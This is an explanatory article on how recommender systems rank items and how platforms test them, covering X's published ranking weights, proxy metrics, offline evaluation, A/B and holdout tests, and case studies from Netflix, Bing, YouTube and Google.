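# Ecosystem effects and unintended consequences of deployed recommender systems

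## How recommender systems work and how they are tested

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a set too large to browse. The items may be posts, videos, songs, news articles or products, and on some platforms flats to rent or routes across a city. Several social networks began with simpler rules, such as a chronological feed, which shows posts in order of time, usually only from accounts the user follows. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) dates the move to ranking by predicted behaviour to 2016 at Instagram and Twitter and to 2021 at Reddit. The paper grew out of a day-long workshop between academics and people from seven large platforms.

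Recommender systems often have unintended effects. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, reviewed 144 articles on the subject and found that the literature is fragmented and its results often disagree. Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, attributes much of the uncertainty to most studies treating users and items as fixed, although both change in response to what the system recommends.

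### From request to feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its default feed, For You, which this section uses as an example. Outsiders cannot check that X runs the code it published, but most large platforms use the same general design. X (2026) described the feed's sequence of steps in the notes to its May release.

When someone opens the app, the software first looks up their recent likes, replies and shares and the accounts they follow. It then retrieves candidate posts from two sources. Recent posts by followed accounts come from a store in memory. To find posts by other accounts, one neural network represents the user as a list of numbers and another does the same for every post. The software multiplies the user's list by each post's list and keeps the posts with the highest products. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything by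 a blocked author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blogger's walkthrough of the code, estimates that there are a few thousand candidates per request.

Next, for each candidate, a larger model estimates the probability that the user will take each of a number of actions. X's notes for May list fifteen such actions, including liking the post, replying, reposting it, lingering on it, following or muting its author, and reporting the post. The blogger counted about sixty in the fuller code of August. X's model is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it bases its estimates on the user's history of engagement. Other platforms often rely mostly on much simpler information. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), the best predictors are in many cases how often this user has engaged with similar items and how often other users have engaged with this one.

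The software combines the predictions into a ranking score, sorts the posts by it and takes the top 50. About 35 reach the screen, since a final check for spam, violence and deleted posts may remove some.

The platform logs what the user does with the recommended posts, and engineers train later versions of the model on those logs. This creates a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape the behaviour that later models are trained on.

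### The ranking score

The core of the score is a weighted sum:

score(user, post) = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₙ × P(action n)

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post. The model learns the probabilities from data. The company sets the weights, w, which are positive for actions it wants and negative for actions it does not want.

X published its weights too, in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which cited TechCrunch. Social Media Today listed the main ones: 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost, 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report. The example below uses three of these weights, with invented probabilities for one user and two posts.

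| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.127 | 0.107 |
| Rant about a referee | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.163 | 0.063 |

With X's weights, the rant scores 0.5 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.05 − 234 × 0.0005 = 0.163 and comes first. If the reply weight drops from 5 to 3 and nothing else changes, the photograph comes first. The order flips at a reply weight of about 4.1. The posts and the user's tastes are the same in both columns.

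The example also shows that reports need a large weight because they are rare. Even for the rant, the predicted probability of a report is only one in two thousand, so a weight the size of the others would barely affect the sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the weights multiply probabilities predicted for a single viewer, and that the formula never counts the likes or reports a post has already received. Some readers of the code were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

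The code then adjusts the summed scores in several ways. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so one busy account can't fill the feed. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. The code can also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place. This is a form of exploration, which means showing items whose appeal is uncertain to learn how users respond.

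Companies change these weights often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the X user Peter Mick tracked the weight on "not interested", a button for rejecting a post, from −43.2 in August 2026 through three intermediate values to −55.72 in early December. By then, the weight on a like had risen to 0.708.

A post's score does not translate directly into the size of its audience. The code that Twitter first released in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the reach. The effect on reach could be smaller or larger, because it depends on how users react to the post and how the system then responds to those reactions. Only Twitter could run the experiment needed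 to measure it.

### What platforms measure

Engagement is what a user does with an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching. Retention is whether users keep coming back, and it is usually measured by daily active users, the number of people who open the service on a given day. Cunningham, who has written about ranking at the Integrity Institute, argues that the leaders of companies that run recommender systems care mainly about long-run retention, see engagement as a means to it, and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. But teams often receive targets for short-term engagement, mainly because it is easier to measure.

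That makes engagement a proxy metric, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is slow or hard to measure. A proxy is unavoidable here because nobody can directly observe how much a single post adds to the chance that its reader will still be using the service next year. Many ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction, so a company can use the proxy for a long time before it encounters a change that moves them in opposite directions.

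### Three kinds of test

Offline evaluation tests a recommender on recorded behaviour, without showing its recommendations to anyone. Engineers hide part of the record, train the model on the rest and measure how well it predicts the hidden part. With a million film ratings, for example, they might train on 900,000 and compare the model's predictions with the other 100,000. The test takes only as long as the computation, but it measures only which of two models better predicts what people did in the past. According to Krauth, researchers hope that a better result on the hidden data will mean a better system once it is live. The record is a biased sample of what users would do, because it consists largely of reactions to items that an earlier system showed them.

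An A/B test is a live experiment in which randomly chosen users get a new version and the rest keep the old one. Random choice makes the two groups alike, apart from chance, in everything except the version they use. Cunningham and colleagues report that tests used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one to two weeks. These tests measure how the change affects users' behaviour in its first days, while most of the platform stays the same. Participants in the workshop agreed that most ranking changes do not affect users' stated satisfaction enough for a test to detect it reliably, and that only the largest platforms have large enough samples to try.

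The comparison also assumes that what happens to one group does not affect the other. This assumption often fails on social networks, a problem known as interference. Pappalardo and colleagues note that choices made by people in the treatment group still affect people in the control group.

A holdout group is a set of users from whom the platform withholds a change for months or years to measure its long-run effect. Teams commonly run one for six to twelve months, often to judge a batch of new features together. Some last far longer. Twitter kept 1% of its users on a chronological feed from 2016, when it introduced ranking for everyone else. A holdout can show whether a gain lasts after the novelty fades and habits settle, and whether a change that looked harmless after two weeks drives users away after a year.

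However, running a test for longer does not fix every problem with a short one. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the long chronological experiments measured effects only on viewers, not on producers or the viewers' peers. Held-out users also browse the same pool of posts as everyone else. If a new ranking has led authors to write differently, both groups read the changed posts, so comparing the groups shows little or none of that change.

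### Four meanings of "maximise"

Critics and companies often argue over whether a platform "maximises engagement". Cunningham and colleagues show that the phrase has four possible meanings, at levels they call topline, holdback, launch and value function.

| Level | Typical measures | How the platform observes them |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking content | Totals for the whole platform |
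| Holdout goal | Differences in views, daily active users and quality | Comparison with a holdout group, over 6–12 months |
| Launch decision | Differences in clicks, views and quality | A/B test, over 1–2 weeks |
| Ranking weight | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality | Computed for each user and item |

A company can thus pursue retention while its software ranks by predicted clicks, as long as clicks are a good guide to retention. Testing whether they are is hard. To find the weights that maximise retention by experiment, a platform would have to run a large, long test for every combination it wanted to try, so in practice it tries few. It could instead search its logs for the actions associated with retention. This gives more precise estimates, but they are biased, because people who reply a lot differ from people who rarely reply in ways that the logs do not record. The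 workshop found no consensus on the best method.

The two rows below the top one each rely on a comparison between users who got something and users who did not. The top row covers the whole platform, so no such comparison exists. When daily active users fall after a year of changes, there is no second platform without those changes for comparison.

### Ecosystem effects

An ecosystem effect is a consequence of how users, producers, companies and the recommender system respond to one another. Users change what they read, whom they follow and how often they return. Producers are anyone who supplies items, such as creators, publishers, sellers or political parties. They change what they make to win exposure, which often brings money. The company watches its metrics and revises its weights, rules and targets. The system retrains on behaviour that its earlier recommendations helped to cause.

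Any of these responses may be small in the first two weeks and large after two years, and each can trigger the others. Anyone assessing a deployed recommender should therefore ask which of its effects a test could have shown beforehand.

In X's code of August 2026, a predicted reply had a weight of 5, or 20 if the author of an original post and the reader follow each other. Authors who know this have a reason to write posts that fish for replies. Mick reports that by early December X had labels for posts that push people to reply and a rule that predicted replies to such posts no longer count, but could not confirm that the rule was already in force. The code does not show how many authors had changed their writing. If many had, a test of the higher weight before the launch would probably have found little sign of the change. Offline evaluation would have had little to work on, because the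 old logs contain few such posts. In an A/B test on 1% of users, authors would have had almost no reason to adapt, since 99% of their readers still had the old ranking. A holdout group kept on the old ranking after the launch would have run long enough for authors to adapt, but its members would have seen the reply-bait too.

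## From 2006: Accuracy measured on past data

For many years, most published research on recommenders used only one of the three kinds of test, offline evaluation, and judged a system by how closely it predicted recorded ratings. The Netflix Prize, a public contest that ran from October 2006 to July 2009, made this accuracy the standard measure of progress.

### The Netflix Prize

Netflix was then mainly a DVD rental company, and it recommended films by predicting how many stars, from one to five, each customer would give them. It released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers, and offered a million dollars to the first team to predict a set of withheld ratings 10% more accurately than its own software, Cinematch. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) describes the rules and the results.

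The measure of accuracy was root mean squared error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted stars − actual stars)²)

Squaring the errors makes large ones count for more. Errors of half a star and one and a half stars average one star, but their RMSE is 1.12. Predicting each film's average rating for every user produced an RMSE of about 1.05. Cinematch reached 0.9525 and the target was 0.8572, so winning the prize required lowering the RMSE by a little under a tenth of a star.

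Netflix split the roughly 2.8 million withheld ratings into two halves. It published each team's error on one half and used the error on the other half to award the prize, so that nobody could win by tuning a system to the published score. More than 50,000 people took part. On 26 July 2009, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached an error of 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. A rival coalition, The Ensemble, matched that error to four decimal places, the precision set by the rules, but lost because it submitted its predictions twenty minutes later.

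Netflix never deployed the full winning system, which blended hundreds of models. Two Netflix engineers, Amatriain and Basilico (2012), wrote on the company's blog, in *Netflix Recommendations*, that the additional accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Netflix was also already using two algorithms from the contest. The winners of the 2007 interim prize had combined 107 algorithms after more than 2,000 hours of work, and Netflix adapted the best two to its full set of more than 5 billion ratings. A simple blend of those two had an RMSE of 0.88, about three-quarters of the way from Cinematch to the target.

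Netflix's business had also changed, as it began streaming in 2007. DVD customers chose carefully because an exchange took more than a day, and a star rating was the main sign that they had watched a film. Streaming customers could try several films in one evening while Netflix recorded which ones they finished. Amatriain and Basilico gave the company's aim as satisfaction and month-to-month retention, and called accurate rating prediction one of many components. Even a correct prediction that someone would give a harrowing documentary five stars doesn't show that they want to watch it tonight. The contest had measured the accuracy of predicted ratings very precisely, but that accuracy had become a less useful proxy for the company's aim.

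### Music Lab

Nearly eight months before the contest opened, Salganik, Dodds and Watts of Columbia University published *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), an experiment on a different limit to prediction. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where each participant also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every count began at zero.

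The experiment measured a song's quality, meaning its appeal to this population when nobody knows what others chose, by its downloads among the people who saw no counts. Downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in all eight worlds than in that group. A song's share of downloads also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

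The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, each participant saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which is a simple recommender with a feedback loop. Both the inequality and the unpredictability were greater in the second version. Some of the increase may have come from the songs' positions on the page, since the new layout changed those as well as making the download counts more prominent.

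Even a forecaster who knew the exact quality of all 48 songs would have to make the same prediction for all eight worlds, because the songs, the starting counts and the kind of listener were the same in each. The outcomes differed, so the prediction could be exactly right in at most one world. Better information about the songs or the listeners would not help, because the differences came from which songs the early arrivals happened to download.

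Offline evaluation takes both the training data and the hidden data from a platform's single history. A model can therefore do well on the hidden data without being able to predict which items will become popular next. This problem affects forecasts of popularity much more than predictions of whether a particular listener will enjoy a particular song. Salganik and his co-authors also acknowledged that their market was artificial, since it had few songs and participants could take part only once and could not share opinions. They expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets.

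### What recorded behaviour leaves out

Users can respond only to what they have seen, and an earlier system chose much of what they saw. In the Netflix data, almost half the customers had rated *Miss Congeniality*, while the least rated film had three ratings. The thousand most rated films accounted for over 62% of all ratings. Average ratings rose noticeably from about the start of 2004. Feuerverger and colleagues could not establish why, but one explanation they considered was the introduction of a recommender system. If that was the cause, the contestants were partly predicting the effects of earlier recommendations.

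*The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes how Netflix later tested the software that ranks its catalogue. Engineers might train 100 variants on data up to two days old, have each one rank the catalogue for a sample of members, and then check how highly it ranked the videos those members played in the last two days. But the members had picked those videos from pages that the existing system had filled. A variant that puts an unfamiliar film first gets no credit for it, even if the members would have loved the film. The test therefore favours variants that resemble the system already in use. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that Netflix relied heavily on such tests "for lack of a better option", and that the tests predicted A/B test results less well than the company would like.

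### Inverse propensity weighting

Engineers can correct part of this bias if they know how likely the old system was to show each item. The method, inverse propensity weighting, divides each recorded response by that probability, so responses to rarely shown items count for more.

In this example, the old system fills a homepage slot at random, showing film A on 95% of visits and film B on 5%. The play counts below are invented.

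| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being shown | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Times shown in 10,000 visits | 9,500 | 500 |
| Plays | 950 | 100 |
| Weight of each play | 1 ÷ 0.95 = 1.05 | 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 |
| Weighted plays | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Estimated play rate if always shown | 10% | 20% |

A raw count of plays makes A look more than nine times as popular as B. After weighting, B comes out twice as good. For a new system that may choose a different film on each visit, the general formula is:

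estimated play rate = (1/N) × sum of (play ÷ p)

N is the number of recorded visits, "play" is 1 or 0, and p is the old system's probability of showing the film it showed. The sum covers only the visits on which the new system would have made the same choice.

With two films and fixed probabilities, dividing plays by showings gives the same answer as weighting. The weights matter when the probabilities differ between visitors. If the old system showed B mostly to horror fans, B's unweighted play rate would overstate its appeal to everybody else. Weighting counts the few other visitors who saw B more heavily, so that they also represent the many who did not.

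Relying on so few people makes the estimate unstable. With 10,000 visits, the typical chance error is about 0.3 percentage points for A and 2 points for B. With 100 visits, B appears about five times, and each play adds 20 points to its estimate. In 37% of such samples, nobody would play B and the estimate would be zero, while two plays would make it 40%. If the old system never showed B, the log contains no data on B to weight.

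*Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix uses exploration to deal with the missing showings. The company randomly chooses what to show a small share of its traffic and logs the exact probability of each choice. Estimating the probabilities afterwards would add another source of bias. Kong and colleagues call the logged probabilities the most important ingredient in offline metrics that track live results.

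One way to make the estimates steadier is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of visits. If B appeared eight times in 100 visits and got two plays, the plain formula would give 40% and the adjusted one 25%. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026), from another Netflix team, used this adjustment for the themed rows of titles on the homepage. It also treated any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, so that no response could count more than 10,000 times, and required at least 100 observations of each row. The cap on weights makes the estimates for the rarest items too low.

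None of these corrections shows how people would adapt to a new system. Every play of B in the log came from someone who was used to a service that mostly showed A. Reweighting changes how much each of those old responses counts, but it adds no responses from people who have seen B every day for a month. If those people tired of B and its play rate fell from 20% to 8%, A would be the better choice, but the estimate from the log would still be higher for B. The log also doesn't include the films that studios would make once they noticed films like B getting the best slot.

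*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) formalizes the problem. Each recommendation policy, once a platform uses it for everyone, produces its own long-run mix of users, items and circumstances. The company wants to know how a new policy will perform in the mix it produces. The paper applies this to small A/B tests, but logs differ from the new policy's mix at least as much, because they come entirely from the old policy's mix.

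### Accuracy and live performance

At the end of the 2010s, academic researchers still relied mostly on offline tests. *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* (Jannach and Bauer, 2020) looked at 117 papers on recommenders from two leading artificial intelligence conferences in 2018 and 2019. More than 92% of them relied on offline experiments alone. At the field's own conference, RecSys, the share was almost three in four. The fallacy is named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary said to have relied too much on measurements that were easy to take during the Vietnam War.

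Jannach and Bauer object that recommendation differs from tasks such as translation, where a more accurate system is a better one. A shop may predict perfectly that a customer wants a product and gain nothing by recommending it, because the customer would have bought it anyway. It may even lose a sale, because the recommendation took the place of something the customer would not otherwise have found. They add that some published gains in accuracy appeared only because researchers had compared their new models with weak or poorly tuned older ones. They acknowledge that complex models have succeeded at YouTube, but argue that a gain of a few per cent on old data leaves it unclear whether anyone is better off.

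In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) tested the link directly by running eleven recommenders in six simulated environments they built. In the main experiments, each recommender began with 100,000 ratings, which the researchers used to compute its offline scores. It then made recommendations to simulated users, collected their ratings and retrained after every round, until it had 200,000 ratings. The researchers measured live performance by the average rating of the recommended items.

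Offline scores on both RMSE and nDCG predicted live performance in all six environments. nDCG measures how near the top of a list a system puts the items that a user rates highly. But beyond a certain point, further improvements in nDCG brought only small increases in the ratings users gave.

Several recommenders also did much better or worse than their offline scores implied. The clearest case was in an environment where seeing items on a topic raises a user's interest in it. A recommender that showed everyone the highest-rated items had scored about as badly offline as random choice. In use, users' ratings of its recommendations climbed well above random because it increased their interest in certain topics, an effect that a score computed on their earlier ratings could not measure. Average interest in two of the topics rose from about 3 to more than 4.5 on a five-point scale. When the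 researchers held tastes fixed and changed nothing else, the recommender again did no better than random.

Another recommender, a neural network named CF-NADE, did much better when tastes were fixed than when they changed. A second neural network, AutoRec, barely beat random choice in the first round but caught up with the best systems after retraining on responses to its own recommendations. The amount of data also affected the rankings. With only 1,000 starting ratings, one of the strongest systems in the full-size experiments finished behind a rival it had beaten there.

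Krauth and colleagues tested offline metrics under favourable conditions. They drew the starting ratings evenly from all pairs of users and items, which removes the bias that an earlier recommender leaves in real logs. Their simulated environments also had no producers who could change what they made. They advise treating failure in a simulation as strong evidence against a system, but success does not guarantee that it will work on a real platform.

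### Recent comparisons

Offline evaluation remains the dominant method in research. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that most academics have no access to a live platform. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026), Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach write that most studies still assess a system at isolated points in time and so miss the effects of feedback loops.

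Tests on real logs can fail even to identify which model best matches users' present tastes. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, used two datasets for which other researchers had later collected much fuller feedback. This feedback came from 51 people who judged a large pool of films and 1,411 users who had watched nearly all of a set of 3,327 short videos. Parajuli and colleagues ranked about a hundred versions of standard recommenders on the ordinary logs and again on the fuller feedback. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

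For films, when the fuller test considered each model's top ten recommendations, the highest agreement (τ) between the two rankings was 0.29, which means they agreed on about 65% of pairs of models, compared with 50% by chance. The best model on the fuller feedback never placed higher than 23rd on the ordinary logs. For videos, τ was negative under every design tested, from −0.17 to −0.59, so the model with the better offline score was usually the worse one. This may partly reflect the test itself, which treated the share of a video watched as a rating and ignored the order of events. Still, an engineer with only the ordinary logs could not have known whether the offline ranking was weakly informative, as for films, or misleading, as for videos.

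Live comparisons are more encouraging, but the answer depends on which outcome a company cares about. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) describe a two-week test that the German online retailer OTTO ran in 2024, with 26.5 million impressions. They divided users into five groups and gave each the same neural network with a different balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. Their offline metric was recall, the share of clicked items that the model had placed in its top 20. A 1% rise in recall went with 0.9% more clicks per impression and 0.2% fewer purchases per click, but the number of units sold still rose. Because all five groups used one model, the test shows how these outcomes trade off within that model, but not whether a company could use recall to choose the best of several different models.

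At Netflix, Kong and colleagues compared reweighted offline estimates with A/B tests of the artwork that represents each title. One change gave the models information about what the images contained, and another merged five models, one for each display format, into a single model. Each change alone improved the offline estimate by between 1% and 2.3% on at least one format, and Netflix counts anything above 1% as large. Neither alone had a detectable effect in live tests of at least four weeks. Together, they raised the offline estimate by as much as 5.7% on one format and the main live metric by 0.127%. The live metric covers all formats at once, so a real gain on a minor format could have been too small to detect in the total.

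Guo and colleagues found much closer agreement. They used reweighted data to estimate how much engagement each homepage row added, and compared the estimates with the results of A/B tests that had removed rows. The offline estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the live results. But there were only 11 tests, and the method is well suited to this question because removing some rows leaves most of the service unchanged and gives members and studios little to adapt to.

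Netflix uses offline tests to decide which ideas deserve a live test. For new ways of representing videos as numbers, Kong and colleagues use a filter that needs even fewer resources. It checks whether a title's most popular preview clip can be identified from the numbers alone. They report that the filter has not yet discarded a candidate that would have won. But in the comparison they describe, only the two top-ranked candidates went on to an A/B test, so Netflix has no live results for the discarded ones.

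## From 2011: Live experiments whose results changed with time

By the early 2010s, the large internet companies used offline scores mainly to choose what to test, and A/B tests to decide what to launch. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, explain why companies wanted a live test before acting. At Microsoft, where they worked, only a third of the ideas tested had improved the metric they were meant to improve. They also cite an estimate that Google ran about 12,000 live experiments in 2009, about 10% of which led to business changes.

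Live tests could mislead too. Several companies found that a poor choice of metric or too short a test could favour the wrong version.

### The Bing bug

Executives at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, tracked its share of all web searches and its revenue per search as long-term goals. Then a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again when they had not found what they wanted, and clicked on more ads because the ads were now more relevant compared with the results around them.

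Judged by those numbers, Bing should have kept the bug. Kohavi and colleagues compare it to a shop that raises its prices, takes more money at first and then loses its customers to competitors. To find a better metric, they split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so only sessions per user and queries per session can respond to the change, and they can move in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten sessions a month and make two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If bad results lead them to make 2.2 queries per session, the total rises by 10% to 22,000. If they later cut back to eight sessions, the total falls to 17,600, 12% below the original.

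Any metric that counts attempts can rise because more attempts fail. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes another Microsoft experiment, in which a bug showed users a blank page and page impressions jumped because people kept refreshing it.

Kohavi and colleagues recommended sessions per user as the key metric for Bing, since satisfied people come back more often. Revenue still counted, but it should not increase at the expense of return visits. But sessions per user is hard to measure precisely. Most metrics become more precise as a test runs longer, but over a month the differences in sessions between light and heavy users grew about as fast as the extra data reduced the error, so the estimate hardly improved. A company that wants to detect a small change in return visits therefore needs more users in the test each day, because running the test longer helps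 little.

### YouTube's move from views to watch time

YouTube had a similar problem with its recommendations. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) tells the story through Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director who took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011. At that time the software used machine learning to maximise clicks on videos, and YouTube counted every click as a success. Views rose quickly, but users often went from one video to the next without finishing any. For example, someone searching for footage of a recent fight might click on a video with a picture of a punch on the cover, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and leave to try another video.

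On 15 March 2012, YouTube began to rank its suggested videos by watch time. In a post for creators, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that it now favoured videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on whatever they watched next. Views fell by about 20% in a day. Goodrow recalled alternating between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising significantly. YouTube later made the same change to its search results and summed up its test results there as "less clicking, more watching".

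Some creators lost much of their audience and advertising income. Several telephoned Goodrow to report that YouTube was broken. One, who had left a job to make what Goodrow described as misleading videos, could no longer pay the mortgage. Others tried to work out what the new ranking would reward. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would finish more of them, while others lengthened them to increase viewing time. YouTube told both groups that length alone would not help. A small A/B test would have missed these reactions, just as it would miss authors on X who start writing posts to attract replies.

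By 2015, YouTube reported that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the change. That figure covers the whole platform, so it does not show how much of the growth the new ranking caused. The sudden fall in views is much easier to attribute to the change. YouTube could call the change a success even if views never recovered, because it had stopped treating them as the goal. Watch time was still a proxy, and it suited the company because longer viewing left room for more ads. YouTube's later demotion of tabloid-style videos first reduced usage and then raised it.

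### Novelty effects and false trends

The first days of a test may not be typical, even with a sensible metric. Users may try a new feature out of curiosity, producing a gain that then fades (a novelty effect), or they may need time to get used to a change, so that its benefit grows (a primacy effect).

Sadeghi and colleagues describe a test on the MSN homepage in which Microsoft replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks rose by 28% on the button, 27% on the one next to it and 4.7% across the whole page. The difference in clicks on the button then shrank rapidly day by day. The researchers believe people clicked it expecting to reach their email on the web, then tried the neighbouring button to see whether that still worked. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying users further.

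When MSN began to open its Hotmail link in a separate window, users clicked the link unusually often at first, probably out of surprise. The long-run effect was smaller but still positive, and Microsoft kept the change.

Kohavi and colleagues warn, however, that most such trends are due to chance. They show a graph from an A/A test, in which both groups had the same version, so the true effect was zero. The estimated effect nevertheless started well below zero, climbed steadily for four days and looked certain to turn positive. The first day's estimate is based on few users, so it is often far from the true value. As more users arrive, the cumulative estimate moves towards the true value, and on a graph this looks like users changing their minds. When a change has no effect, the first day's estimate has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that would contain 95% of results after 21 days.

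They found no Microsoft experiment in which novelty or primacy had turned a statistically significant effect into a significant effect in the opposite direction. More often, significant effects grew in their original direction. They concluded that extending a test that is significantly negative after two weeks has little value. This is good evidence against expecting a failing feature to recover, but it covers only reversals that could have happened while the test was running. A company that stops every negative test after two weeks would miss a recovery that takes three months.

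### How Google measured what users learn

Google's search advertising team studied how the quality of ads slowly changes people's willingness to click on them. People who often see irrelevant ads, or who click on an ad and land on a poor page, become less willing to click on any ad, which the team called ads blindness. After good ads, people become more willing to click, which it called ads sightedness. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) presents ways to measure and predict these changes.

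Extra ads have both an immediate and a learned effect on clicks. Running an A/B test for months and comparing the groups is not enough to measure the learned effect, because the immediate effect is usually much larger and changes with the season and with every update to the rest of the system. In their summary of the work, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, the three researchers say they found it basically impossible to remove these changes by statistical modelling, so they changed the experiment instead.

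Their first solution was a post-period. After the treatment group has been shown more ads for several months, both groups get the same ads, which removes the immediate effect. If the former treatment group still clicks less, its earlier experience must be the reason.

Kohavi and colleagues had found the same lingering differences at Bing, where they distorted later experiments because Bing reused its groups of users from one test to the next. After one 47-day test, the difference in sessions per user took about three weeks to fade. Three months after a bug gave users a very bad experience, the affected group had still not fully recovered. Bing's engineers looked for ways to mix such users evenly into both groups of the next test, while the researchers at Google wanted to measure the leftover difference.

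A post-period gives no answer until the treatment has ended, which may take months. The second solution was a comparison group that Google drew afresh every day. One group of users gets the extra ads throughout. Each day, Google also picks a new random set from a large pool of people who normally have the old ads, and gives them the extra ads for that day only. Both groups see the same ads on the same day, so the season and any software updates affect them equally. They differ only in what they saw before:

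learned change on day t = clicks by people with extra ads since day 0 − clicks by people with extra ads only on day t

Google identified people by cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a browser, and the method is therefore called cookie-cookie-day.

The team plotted the learned change for ten different alterations to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, the willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off, approximately along an exponential curve:

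learned change on day t = L × (1 − e^(−βt))

L is the change that users eventually reach, and β sets how fast they approach it. A single value of β fitted all ten curves reasonably well. The half-life, which is the time needed to cover half the remaining distance to L, is 0.693 ÷ β.

### A worked example

In this invented case, a platform shows more ads and total ad clicks rise by 5% at once. Users' willingness to click then falls towards a level 8% below where it began, with a half-life of 45 days. The number of clicks on day t, compared with the control group, is:

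1.05 × [1 − 0.08 × (1 − 0.5^(t/45))]

The table sets the control group's daily clicks at 100.

| Day | Extra ads that day only | Extra ads since day 0 | Effect compared with control | Learned change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 105.0 | +5.0% | 0 |
| 14 | 105 | 103.4 | +3.4% | −1.6% |
| 45 | 105 | 100.8 | +0.8% | −4.0% |
| 59 | 105 | 100.0 | 0 | −4.8% |
| 90 | 105 | 98.7 | −1.3% | −6.0% |
| In the end | 105 | 96.6 | −3.4% | −8.0% |

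A two-week test would show a gain of about 4.2% from the extra ads, because tests usually average over their whole length and the early days were the best. A 90-day test analysed in the same way would still show a gain of 1.1%, although by then the platform would be losing clicks every day. The total losses would not outweigh the early gains until about day 143.

Comparing the two groups that see extra ads avoids this. On day 45, the long-exposed group makes 100.8 clicks, 4% fewer than the 105 made by the group with extra ads for one day. Suppose day 45 falls in a holiday season, when extra ads immediately raise clicks by 7% instead of 5%. The long-exposed group then makes 102.7 clicks, and someone comparing it with the control group might think users were coming to like the ads. But the group with extra ads for one day makes 107, so the gap is still 4%.

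If the platform ended the treatment on day 90 and gave everyone the old ads, the treated group would start the post-period making 94 clicks for every 100 in the control group, which matches the 6% learned change in the table.

A company can also use the curve to estimate the end point before users reach it, but the estimate depends on users continuing to follow the same curve. In this example, users would have covered less than a fifth of the distance after two weeks.

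### What Google changed

Each of Google's long-term studies usually took about three months, so the company could not run one for every proposal. The researchers used the few completed studies to build a model that predicts the learned change from measurements available in a short test, mainly the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they lead to. The model worked for a fairly large class of changes in which ads appear, but the effects of changes to the ads' visual design were much harder to predict.

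In 2011, Google changed its formula for ranking search ads to account for the long-term effect of showing each one. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. It introduced one of these cuts over ten weeks, extending it to another 10% of traffic each week. The researchers, quoted in Gwern's *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* (2017), report that the click rate jumped in each group as soon as it got fewer ads, and then kept climbing. The longer a group had been shown fewer ads, the higher its click rate, as one would expect if users were learning that the remaining ads were worth reading.

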